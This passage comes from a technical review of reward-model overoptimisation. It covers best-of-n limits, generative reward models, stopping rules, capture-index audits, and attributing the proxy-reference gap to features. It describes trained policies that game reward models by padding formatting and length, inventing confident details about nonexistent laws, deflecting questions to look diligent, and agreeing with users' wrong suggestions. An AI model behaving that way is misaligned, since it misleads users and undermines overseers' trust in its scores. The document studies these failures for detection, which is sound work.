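The maximum gain therefore rises very slowly with more data. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.58 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises that limit to 3.77. The KL budget for 300,000 comparisons is about 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at around 1,600 draws. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so we can use the formula to work out how the budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

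The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference. It labelled answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average reference score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

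A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation. The two curves are nearly identical over this range of M, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. For the larger proxies the square root did significantly better. The experiments therefore firmly support very slow growth, but support the square root less strongly. The experiments increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the runs with more data also had more varied data. No one has tested the formula with human labels or with actual reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues approximated by reweighting the sampled answers.

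The bound limits how high the reference score can get, but it doesn't predict a fall, and the idealised proxy in the proof never causes one. That proxy gives each answer the best estimate of its reference score that the comparisons allow, which for an unfamiliar answer is the average. Optimisation therefore doesn't favour unfamiliar answers, and the average proxy score of the chosen answers equals their average reference score. Limited data alone produces a plateau. The reference score falls only if the reward model also gives some answers high scores that its data doesn't justify.

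### Runs where the two ratings move apart

Many developers now use generative reward models, language models that read two answers and write which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied them on short stories. Their reference evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, labelled pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. Each policy wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, and the researchers used DPO to update it on the proxy's verdicts.

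They saved the policy's stories every ten steps and had both the proxy and the reference evaluator compare them. They then computed Elo ratings from these comparisons. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The two evaluators' ratings are on separate scales, so the difference between them is meaningless, but each can show whether the policy is getting better or worse.

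In one run, where the policy and the reasoning proxy each had 4 billion parameters, the reference rating peaked at 803 around step 320. By step 460 it had fallen to 502, while the proxy's own rating had risen from 1808 to 1972. A fall of 301 points means the reference evaluator would pick the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. This was a single run, and the ratings are noisy, since the reference rating dropped by 76 points in the last ten steps alone, but the overall fall still looks too large to be only noise.

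Most of the best runs show no such fall. The six runs with the highest reference ratings all peaked at step 420 or later, out of about 460. On average, policies trained with verdict-only proxies ended 60 points below their peak, and those trained with reasoning proxies ended 130 below. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since the highest of 47 noisy ratings is probably inflated by chance. An average loss of 60 points could therefore come from runs that had only levelled off.

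Policy size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. With a reasoning proxy of 4 billion parameters, quality peaked near the end of training for the two smallest policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Raychev and colleagues counted steps and a larger policy may move further with each step. With a verdict-only proxy of the same size, the largest policy didn't peak until step 450, so a capable policy doesn't always peak early.

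In these experiments, reducing DPO's penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from about 380 to 1122. This fits the idea that a penalty works like early stopping, which protects a run that would otherwise go past its peak but limits the gains of a run that hasn't reached it.

High reference ratings did not always mean good writing. In one run with a verdict-only proxy, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The evaluator can't detect this repetition because it is given only one pair at a time, though any reader who saw more than a few of the stories would notice it.

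### Why some runs level off

The training runs of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also plateaued without falling. Several mechanisms can produce a plateau, and the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify which one caused it.

Quality may plateau because the answers are already as good as they can get. It may also plateau because the reward model can no longer distinguish the better of two good answers, as in the analysis of Aouad and colleagues. Further selection then raises the proxy score but is random with respect to quality. A strong KL penalty can also hold the policy in place, in which case the plateau shows only that the policy has stopped changing.

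Sometimes the fall is just out of reach. In the earlier example of sound and fabricated answers, strong selection ruined the results because the scores of the fabricated answers varied more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates how many draws this takes when answers are either right or wrong. If the proxy scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

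n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose right answers score 2 points higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000, and if it is 1.25, at about 80 trillion. The third reward model has the same kind of flaw as the first, but no best-of-n experiment could draw enough samples to expose it. Reinforcement learning might expose it, because it can move the policy much further.

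Averaging across prompts can also hide a fall in quality. The crossover comes at a different point for each prompt, so some answers may be getting worse while others are still improving, and the average can stay flat. An auditor who sees a plateau should therefore check the reference scores for separate groups of prompts before concluding that the extra optimisation is harmless.

### Choosing when to stop

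The developer needs reference scores from several points during optimisation, but these can be widely spaced because quality changes slowly near its peak. According to the formulas of Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses 9% of the maximum gain for best-of-n and 5% for reinforcement learning, while continuing to twice the ideal loses 17% and 8%. These percentages are the same for every α and β, so checkpoints at 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats would usually be enough to find a good place to stop.

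For best-of-n, a single large batch of scored answers gives the average quality for every n up to the batch's size. *Whether or Where?* explains, citing Khalaf and colleagues, that this works because best-of-n depends on the reward model only through the average quality of answers at each proxy percentile. Suppose four answers, in order of increasing proxy score, have reference scores of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. One draw has an average reference score of 0.45. If best-of-2 draws a random pair, the answer with the highest proxy score wins half of the time, the second a third and the third a sixth, which raises the average to 0.55. Best-of-3 gives 0.45 again and best-of-4 gives 0.30, so the developer should use two draws. Khalaf and colleagues automate this search with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs the reference scores only once.

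Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, because each checkpoint produces new answers that need new scores. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that stops training jobs on a shared computing platform based on their scores on separate evaluations. In a simulation with both healthy and overoptimised runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point caused far more false alarms, and watching for a plateau in the training loss missed many more of the overoptimised runs. The rule hasn't yet been tested on real training runs.

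A fixed KL limit is a poor substitute for reference scores, since the right limit varies with the reward model, the data and the method. A fixed limit also may not hold quality steady. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the reference score depended only on the KL divergence, but Kwa and colleagues describe how quality could fall at a constant divergence if the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed. The policy's rare exploits could become more extreme, with the extra divergence offset by worse ordinary answers.

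If the reference score has levelled off, the best checkpoint is usually the one where the plateau begins. Later checkpoints have higher proxy scores but no confirmed improvement, and their answers are less like those used to check either evaluator. If the reference evaluator shares some of the reward model's errors, true quality may already be falling while the reference score is flat. The developer should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its quality, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate its checkpoint's true quality.

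## How is a rescoring audit run, and how is the gap measured?

Suppose a developer trains a policy for 600 steps and collects its answers to the same 500 prompts at the start, at step 300 and at the end. The reward model and the reference evaluator score all of them, with these averages:

| | Start | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, raw score | 3.3 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Reference evaluator, raw score | 11.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 |

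The proxy score has risen by 3 and the reference score by 4, but these gains can't be compared directly because the two evaluators use different units. On a common scale, worked out below, the reference score has risen only 40% as much as the proxy score. Most of the work in an audit goes into avoiding mistakes like comparing the raw gains, and some of these mistakes happen before there are any scores to compare.

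### Collecting the answers

Using the same prompts for both sets of answers rules out the possibility that the later answers score higher only because their prompts were easier. It also makes the result more precise, because much of the variation between prompts cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the scores on 500 prompts have a standard deviation of 1 both before and after optimisation. With two separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.063. With one set, and a correlation of 0.6 between each prompt's two scores, it is 0.040, which would otherwise take 1,250 prompts in each set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend this paired comparison because it requires nothing extra. The first paper also warns that prompts in related groups, such as several questions about one document, carry less information than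 the same number of unrelated prompts, so the error calculation should treat each group as a unit.

The sampling settings should match too, and the length limit needs particular care because optimisation often makes answers longer. When Wang and colleagues tested public models with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the limit cut off 13% of one model's answers before preference training and 41% after. A comparison at that limit is partly between complete answers and truncated ones.

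The prompts also have to be new to the reward model, which may be unusually accurate on prompts it has seen. That would make the gap look too small.

The reference evaluator should also be held out, meaning that its scores have influenced neither training nor selection. If a developer trains twenty policies and keeps the one with the highest reference score, selection inflates that score, just as it inflates a proxy score. Rescoring the winner on new prompts corrects for luck with the original prompts, but if the winner was chosen for an answering style that the reference evaluator overrates, only a different evaluator can reveal the problem. Monitoring the reference score does no harm if the score isn't used for training or selection. Wang and colleagues, for example, had their reference models score 10% of the training answers as a monitor but kept those scores out of the reward.

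### Putting both scores on one scale

The usual method is to choose a fixed set of answers, the normalisation set, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each evaluator's scores on it. Each later score is then normalised by subtracting that evaluator's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the reward model's scores on the normalisation set have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the reference evaluator's have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. In the invented run, the reward model's normalised average score then goes from 0.2 to 1.6 to 2.2, while the reference evaluator's goes from 0.2 to 1.2 to 1.0.

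The same mean and standard deviation must apply at every checkpoint. Normalising each checkpoint's answers separately would set every average to zero and erase the improvement. The set of answers used to calculate them also affects the measured gain. If it included many terrible answers that only the reference evaluator scored low, that evaluator's standard deviation might be 10 instead of 5, which would halve the reference gain without any change in the policy.

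Researchers have normalised scores in different ways. Wang and colleagues pooled the answers of their three starting policies. Gao and colleagues centred scores on the starting policy and rescaled the proxies so that their predicted preferences matched the reference model's as closely as possible. Aouad and colleagues measured gains from n = 1 and divided them by a fixed standard deviation of the reference score. Gaps reported in different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

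Even when both evaluators report the percentage of checklist criteria met, the gap between their scores can change while the weaker evaluator stays equally lenient. Suppose the stronger evaluator is accurate, and the weaker one credits every criterion that an answer meets and 40% of those it doesn't. If the policy improves from meeting 50% of the criteria to meeting 60%, the weaker evaluator's score rises only from 70% to 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

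Yang and colleagues look only at whether the proxy and reference scores diverge, and don't interpret the size of the gap. In their medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge can't produce that pattern, but they acknowledge that a reference judge could produce it if its errors changed as the policy changed.

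### Three measures on one run

With both scores on one scale, the developer can compute three measures. The proxy-reference gap is the proxy gain minus the reference gain. The capture index is 1 − (reference gain / proxy gain), the share of the proxy gain not matched by the reference gain. Wang and colleagues took the name from economics, where a "captured" regulator serves the firms it oversees. The loss since the peak is the highest reference score so far minus the current one.

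| | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reference gain | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Proxy-reference gap | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Capture index | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Loss since the peak | 0 | 0.2 |

A capture index of 0 means the reference evaluator confirms the whole proxy gain, and 1 means it confirms none. An index above 1 means the answers have become worse than they were at the start. The index can also cover part of a run. Between steps 300 and 600 the proxy score rose by 0.6 and the reference score fell by 0.2, so the index for that stretch is 1 + 0.2/0.6 ≈ 1.33. The second half of training therefore did harm, which the overall figure of 0.60 does not show.

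The gap alone doesn't show which score moved. It would also be 1.2 if the proxy score had risen by 0.2 and the reference score had fallen by 1.0, which is a much worse outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* therefore recommends also reporting the two scores separately.

### When the measures mislead

The capture index is unstable when the proxy gain is small. If the proxy gain early in training is 0.05 and the reference gain is 0.02 ± 0.04, the index could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues computed it only when the proxy gain was at least 0.25. To get the index between two checkpoints, they estimated the two gains there and computed the index from them, because the index at the earlier checkpoint was sometimes undefined.

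An index above zero also doesn't mean that anything unusual has happened. If the two normalised scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, answers whose proxy score is one standard deviation above the mean have reference scores that are, on average, ρ standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n then yields a reference gain of ρ times the proxy gain, so the capture index is 1 − ρ at every n. In the earlier example, where the proxy score was the sum of quality and an equally variable error, ρ is 0.71 and the index is 0.29. The unconfirmed share of the same gain was a half before normalisation. It is smaller afterwards because normalising divides the proxy score by its larger standard deviation.

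A noisy reference evaluator raises the index further. If its independent error is as large as the proxy's, ρ drops to 0.5 and the index rises from 0.29 to 0.5, even though the policy and reward model are unchanged. The noise inflates the standard deviation that the reference gain is divided by, but doesn't bias the average reference score. Averaging several reference scores for each answer reduces this effect.

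*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, removes the ordinary shortfall with a measure called the regret gap:

regret gap = proxy gain − α × reference gain

Here α is the slope of the proxy score against the reference score during the first 10% of training. If the proxy score in the invented run rose steadily by 1.4 for every 1.0 of reference score until step 300, α is 1.4. The regret gap is then zero at step 300 and 2.0 − 1.4 × 0.8 = 0.88 at the end, all of it from the second half. The method assumes that the early gains are genuine. If the policy exploits the reward model from the first steps, the exploitation raises α and the regret gap doesn't count it.

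Subtracting scores also assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality, which is doubtful for many evaluators. Replacing every proxy score s with e^s would leave each best-of-n choice unchanged, but it would change the proxy gain, the gap and the capture index. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the rank of each proxy score among the answers to the same prompt. They then examine how the average reference score varies with that rank. If only the order of the reference scores is meaningful too, the developer can report how often the reference evaluator prefers the optimised answer to the starting one. This win rate ignores how much better or worse each answer is, so a policy that slightly improves 90% of its answers and ruins the other 10% still has a win rate of 90%.

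A mean gap can also hide how the errors are distributed. A mean gap of 1.2 could come from overrating every answer by 1.2 or from overrating one answer in ten by 12. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* argues that comparing means misses disagreements among the highest scores, so it compares the whole distributions of proxy and reference scores. But two evaluators can produce identical distributions while disagreeing about which answers are good, so the difference for each answer is worth keeping as well.

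For checklists, Mahmoud and colleagues take the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and compute the weighted share that all three reference judges reject. This share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run with the weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The measure focuses on what the policy has just learned, so credit that the starting policy already received by mistake doesn't affect it.

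### How far to optimise, and by which method

An audit that checked only the end of the invented run would find a reference gain of 0.8 and miss the better policy at step 300. The first checkpoint can also come too late. In a pilot run by Wang and colleagues, the KL divergence had passed 4 nats, close to the maximum for best-of-256 sampling, before the first scheduled evaluation. They reran the pilot with an evaluation every 10 steps.

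For best-of-n, where one pool of N scored answers per prompt is enough, the calculation sorts the answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The chance that best-of-n keeps the answer in position i is then

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the draws in which answer i is included and all the others rank below it. These chances are the weights for averaging the reference scores. At n = N, all the weight falls on one answer per prompt, so the estimate is noisiest where the optimisation is strongest. The curve also can't be extended past N. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a fall at some larger n.

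Auditors who plan to use reinforcement learning should test it too, because it can produce answers that best-of-n can't. Since the two methods use KL so differently, Gao and colleagues also compared them by plotting the reference score against the proxy score, which made the curves look much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak reference score.

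### How certain is the result?

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, recomputes the capture index, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep all of a prompt's scores together, because separating them loses the benefit of pairing.

This interval accounts for variation from the choice of prompts but not from the random seed used in training, which can change the resulting policy even when all other settings are identical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that when the same recipe was trained repeatedly with only the seed changed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. An audit of a single run may therefore measure that run precisely and still be wrong about the method.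 Three seeds are a common compromise, and with so few it's better to show each result than to rely on an interval.

Chance also inflates the peak, so the loss since the peak can look positive even if quality has only levelled off. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with no true loss, subtracting the final score from the raw maximum gave an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations. They switched to a smoothed version, which gave 0.02. It uses only every fifth checkpoint, averages neighbouring points in threes, and subtracts the mean of the last three points from the highest of these averages.

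Gui and colleagues instead widen the interval to account for searching for the peak. In one test, a reward model chose among answers to maths problems without seeing the problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8, so they counted the drop as real. When a placeholder replaced the missing problem, the drop was 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.3, so they did not count it as real.

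In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 75 training runs to measure how much the best checkpoint's lead shrinks on fresh questions. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. The checkpoints in these runs differed little, so choosing among them could gain little. Selection should work better when reinforcement learning causes a large fall in quality, but the chosen checkpoint's score would still be inflated.

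*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for the average exaggeration when a developer picks the best of K measured candidates:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. For twelve checkpoints with σ = 0.05 and h² = 0.5, the exaggeration is 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.63 ≈ 0.04. This estimate is rough because checkpoints from one run are not independent.

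### A full example

The audit by Wang and colleagues uses nearly all of these precautions. They built policies and reward models from small open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They used 20,000 prompts for the reward models, 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for evaluation, with no overlap between the sets. They also fixed their main analyses in advance and logged every later change along with the data they had seen by then, which makes it harder to choose a measure for its attractive result.

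All the reward models were trained on comparisons from one pool of 111,515, to which the three policies had contributed equally. After training on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen reward model agreed with the reference on 86.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. A smaller gap for Qwen might therefore have reflected only its greater accuracy. To control for this, the researchers trained a weaker Qwen version on 3,000 comparisons, and for reinforcement learning they used a Qwen and a Llama reward model that were both 79.8% accurate.

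One reference reward model was built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and averaging their normalised scores limits the influence of either family. These two models also labelled the comparisons in the training pool, so the gap measures how far the proxies fall short of the reference models rather than human judgement.

For best-of-n, each of the three policies generated 256 answers to each of the 1,000 prompts. The reference score didn't fall at any n up to 256. At n = 64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 preference comparisons to 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

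The reinforcement learning runs covered the four pairings of Qwen and Llama, with three seeds per pairing and 600 steps per run. The table compares the capture index for the two methods at a KL divergence of 4 nats and also shows its value at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Reward model | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
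| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The negative value means that early training improved the reference score by more than the proxy score. The range of 41% to 66% given earlier comes from the final column.

The correlation between these reward models and the reference score was about 0.71, so the simple normal model predicts a capture index of about 0.29. The best-of-n results are all fairly close to that, but by step 600 the index under reinforcement learning was well above it. This suggests that the policies had learned to exploit the reward models, for instance by inventing confident details, rather than just benefiting from random errors. The comparison is rough because best-of-n depends on the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which may differ from the overall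 correlation.

In one Qwen run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The reference score peaked at step 370, and its later decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the main runs, the reference score fell by between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. They point out that the score fell by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, but by at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. However, 0.067 is within the range of the main runs, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

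The capture index depended more on the policy than on the reward model. The same Qwen reward model had an index of 0.41 with the Qwen policy and 0.61 with the Llama policy. The researchers attribute this to the Llama policy starting out weaker and having less real quality to gain. The Llama policies also moved further, reaching 179 and 261 nats of KL by step 600, compared with 112 and 119 for the Qwen policies. The researchers' comparison of pairings at equal KL stops at 64 nats, so it does not cover these distances. Whatever the cause, a capture index describes a pairing of policy and reward model, so a developer who wants to compare two reward models should optimise the same starting policy against both.

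## Which mistakes of the reward model does the gap reveal?

Two reward models can have almost the same capture index and make very different mistakes. The index ended at 0.41 when Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy against a Qwen reward model, and at 0.43 when they trained it against a Llama reward model. The first policy invented details about almost every nonexistent law or novel the researchers asked about, while the second didn't answer most ordinary factual questions.

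The gap doesn't show which of these problems caused it, and they need different fixes. Auditors look for causes by comparing answers that the reward model scores differently but the stronger evaluator scores the same, by removing a suspected feature from an answer and rescoring it, and by asking questions designed to provoke a particular error.

### Comparing answers with equal reference scores

If two answers to the same prompt have the same reference score but very different proxy scores, something in the answer with the higher proxy score has raised that score without raising the reference score. One pair could differ in dozens of ways, but comparing a few hundred pairs shows which differences recur.

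For best-of-n, Wang and colleagues searched the 256 answers to each prompt for pairs whose reference scores differed by at most 0.15 standard deviations, and took the pair with the largest difference in proxy score. For reinforcement learning, they paired the first and last answers to a prompt if the reference score had barely changed and the proxy score had risen. They kept the 228 pairs with large proxy differences and reasonably long answers. A language model then listed what each answer had that the other lacked, without judging which was better, and a clustering algorithm sorted the 2,369 descriptions into 25 groups.

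Structured formatting came up in 36% of the pairs, and 80% of those descriptions attributed it to the answer that the reward model overrated. Concluding summaries came up in 29% of pairs, and 91% of those descriptions attributed them to the overrated answer. For lists of external resources, the figures were 25% and 76%. Self-praise was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader. Matching on the reference score was essential, because in a pilot without it, the groups were mostly about differences in quality.

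A developer who has already noticed an odd behaviour can trace it to the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found two thirds of the mentions in the 2.5% of answers that used a "Nerdy" personality setting. It compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison controls for the task but not for quality, although the words seem unlikely to improve so many kinds of answer.

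Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. A behaviour can therefore appear on prompts where the reward model that caused it was never used.

Paired comparisons can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. An answer with a concluding summary probably has headings and bullet points too, and any of these might explain its higher proxy score. To separate their effects, the auditor has to change one feature at a time.

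### Editing out one feature

The essay about Venus's nonexistent moon had a proxy score of 1.9 and a reference score of −0.8, a difference of 2.7. Suppose an auditor deletes only the invented diameter, orbital period and year of discovery. The proxy score drops to 0.9 and the reference score rises to −0.3, which reduces the difference by 1.5, to 1.2. The proxy-reference gap on this prompt was 3.5, so the deleted details account for 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, of the gap. If deleting only the section headings instead lowers the proxy score to 1.6 and leaves the reference score unchanged, the headings account for 0.3/3.5, or about 9%.

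Both evaluators have to score the edited answer, because a feature may raise the proxy score by making the answer better. Concluding summaries, for example, appeared overwhelmingly on the overrated side of the matched pairs. But when Wang and colleagues removed them, the reference score usually fell by more than the proxy score, so the summaries' share of the gap was negative in most pairings of policy and reward model.

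The researchers wrote eight fixed rules, each of which removes one feature and keeps the remaining text word for word. The features were formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, template phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and resource lists. Deleting the answer would ruin the measurement, so they checked the rules by hand and on the full set of outputs. None of the 10,907 edits that removed a summary also removed a line containing the answer.

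Formatting accounted for 35% of the gap when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, and for 8% when the Llama policy did. For the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% with either policy, and resource lists accounted for about 5%. So formatting was not a universal weakness that a developer could correct in every reward model.

The Qwen policy also seems to have learned its use of formatting during training. At step 100, the share was −20%, meaning that removing the formatting lowered the reference score more than the proxy score. By step 600, the share had risen to 35%. Formatting made no such contribution in best-of-n.

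Larger public models show a similar rise in formatting, though not necessarily for the same reason. In three model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training with DPO, then stayed flat in a final stage that used automatically checkable rewards. This links the formatting to preference training but doesn't show that it was unwarranted.

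### What formatting and length leave unexplained

Length is harder to isolate, because cutting an answer in half also removes half of its content. Wang and colleagues instead compared answers of different lengths that policies trained with different random seeds wrote to the same prompt. They measured how the proxy and reference scores changed with log length, then multiplied the difference between the two slopes by the growth in log length over training.

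For the Qwen policy trained against the Llama reward model, each additional unit of log length was associated with a 0.15 higher proxy score and a 0.05 higher reference score, a difference of 0.10. The average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens, or about 1.36 log units. Length was therefore associated with roughly 0.14 standard deviations of the gap, or 30% of it.

| Policy | Reward model | All eight rules | Length | Unexplained |
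|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 30% | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen | Llama | 6% | 30% | 64% |
| Llama | Qwen | 12% | 14% | 74% |
| Llama | Llama | 9% | 22% | 69% |

For the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, applying all eight rules explains less of the gap than removing formatting alone, because some of the other features have negative shares. The last column shows what remains after subtracting both shares. The true remainder is probably larger, because the length estimate partly counts formatting again. Between half and three quarters of the gap is therefore unexplained, and more in some cases.

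The length estimate is a correlation, so it doesn't imply that shorter answers would be better. Longer answers had slightly higher reference scores for the Qwen policies and lower ones for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies were elaborating while the Llama policies were padding. When they added a length penalty for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, its answers shortened to 152 tokens. Separate judges then preferred the final answers to the starting ones 60% of the time, down from 67% without the penalty.

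### When an edit changes something else

Much of the remainder presumably comes from what the answers claim and how confidently they claim it. No fixed rule can remove confidence from an answer, but a language model can rewrite the answer in a more tentative tone. However, the model may also fix the grammar, drop an example or tidy the layout, and those changes will affect the reward model's score too.

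In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make each review start with a consonant. One review's proxy score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked, so the increase may not mean that the proxy penalises opening vowels.

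The researchers solve this by rewriting the answer twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, and this version, still free of typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite with the original, gives an effect of zero, as expected for an opening vowel. Across the whole test, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly wrong.

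The errors cancel if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's. If a language model always shortens an answer when making it more confident and lengthens it when making it less confident, the two rewrites differ in both confidence and length, so rewriting twice doesn't cancel the error.

In real reward models, the preference for length looked much stronger when Reber and colleagues compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they used the double-rewrite test. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for length. The improvement was smaller than the comparison of averages suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. These tests measure only the reward model, so to explain a gap, an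 auditor would also need to score the same rewrites with the reference evaluator and compare the two effects.

Removing a feature also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge model gave plain rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature but 8.0 when they removed one. The paper's method raised the score for removals to 9.3, and a second judge model's scores showed the same pattern. If traces of the feature survive the edit, the measured effect will be too small.

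Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) use perturbation tests to separate a scorer's sensitivity to surface features from its sensitivity to content. The tests need two kinds of edit. Turning a bulleted list into a paragraph changes an answer's appearance but not its meaning, so a good evaluator's score should hardly move. Replacing a correct drug dose with a dangerous one changes the meaning but barely changes the appearance, so the score should drop sharply. If a reward model's score moves a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the second, a policy can gain more reward by improving layout than by getting facts right.

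### Asking questions that invite the error

Editing can only test features present in the answers, and ordinary prompts may rarely bring out the worst features. Few of Wang and colleagues' evaluation prompts had a false premise or no possible answer, so the team wrote roughly 300 questions on nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, with names assembled from random syllables. One asked about the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify that such a law exists.

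The researchers also asked 300 real factual questions and had a language model label every answer. They checked 50 of the labels by hand and found one borderline case. The table gives the results before training and after 600 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Policy | Trained against | Real questions: correct | Real questions: no answer | Nonexistent things: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
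| Qwen | (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The policies invented details in most cases even before training, and training with the Qwen reward model raised this to nearly all cases. On the starting policies' answers, the reward model had scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty, while the reference evaluator had scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below.

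Training against the Llama reward model greatly reduced invention, but only because the policies mostly stopped answering. They hadn't learned to tell real things from fictitious ones, and the Llama policy ended up answering one real question in fifty correctly. Anyone who ran only the probe for invention would mistake this for a success. Instead of answering, the policies typically explained how the user could look the information up, and Wang and colleagues describe this reward model as rewarding displays of diligence.

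An auditor could not have predicted all of this from the scores before training. On the starting Llama policy's answers, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.56 above honest uncertainty, yet training against it cut invention from 95% to 30%. Deflection may have scored higher than both. An auditor who compares only two behaviours can easily miss a third that the policy eventually adopts.

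Another probe tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the share of answers choosing it rose by 57 percentage points for the Qwen starting policy and 64 for the Llama one, counting only answers that chose either the suggested option or the right one. Both reward models gave answers that followed the suggestion about the same proxy scores as those that didn't, while their reference scores were 0.40 to 1.43 lower.

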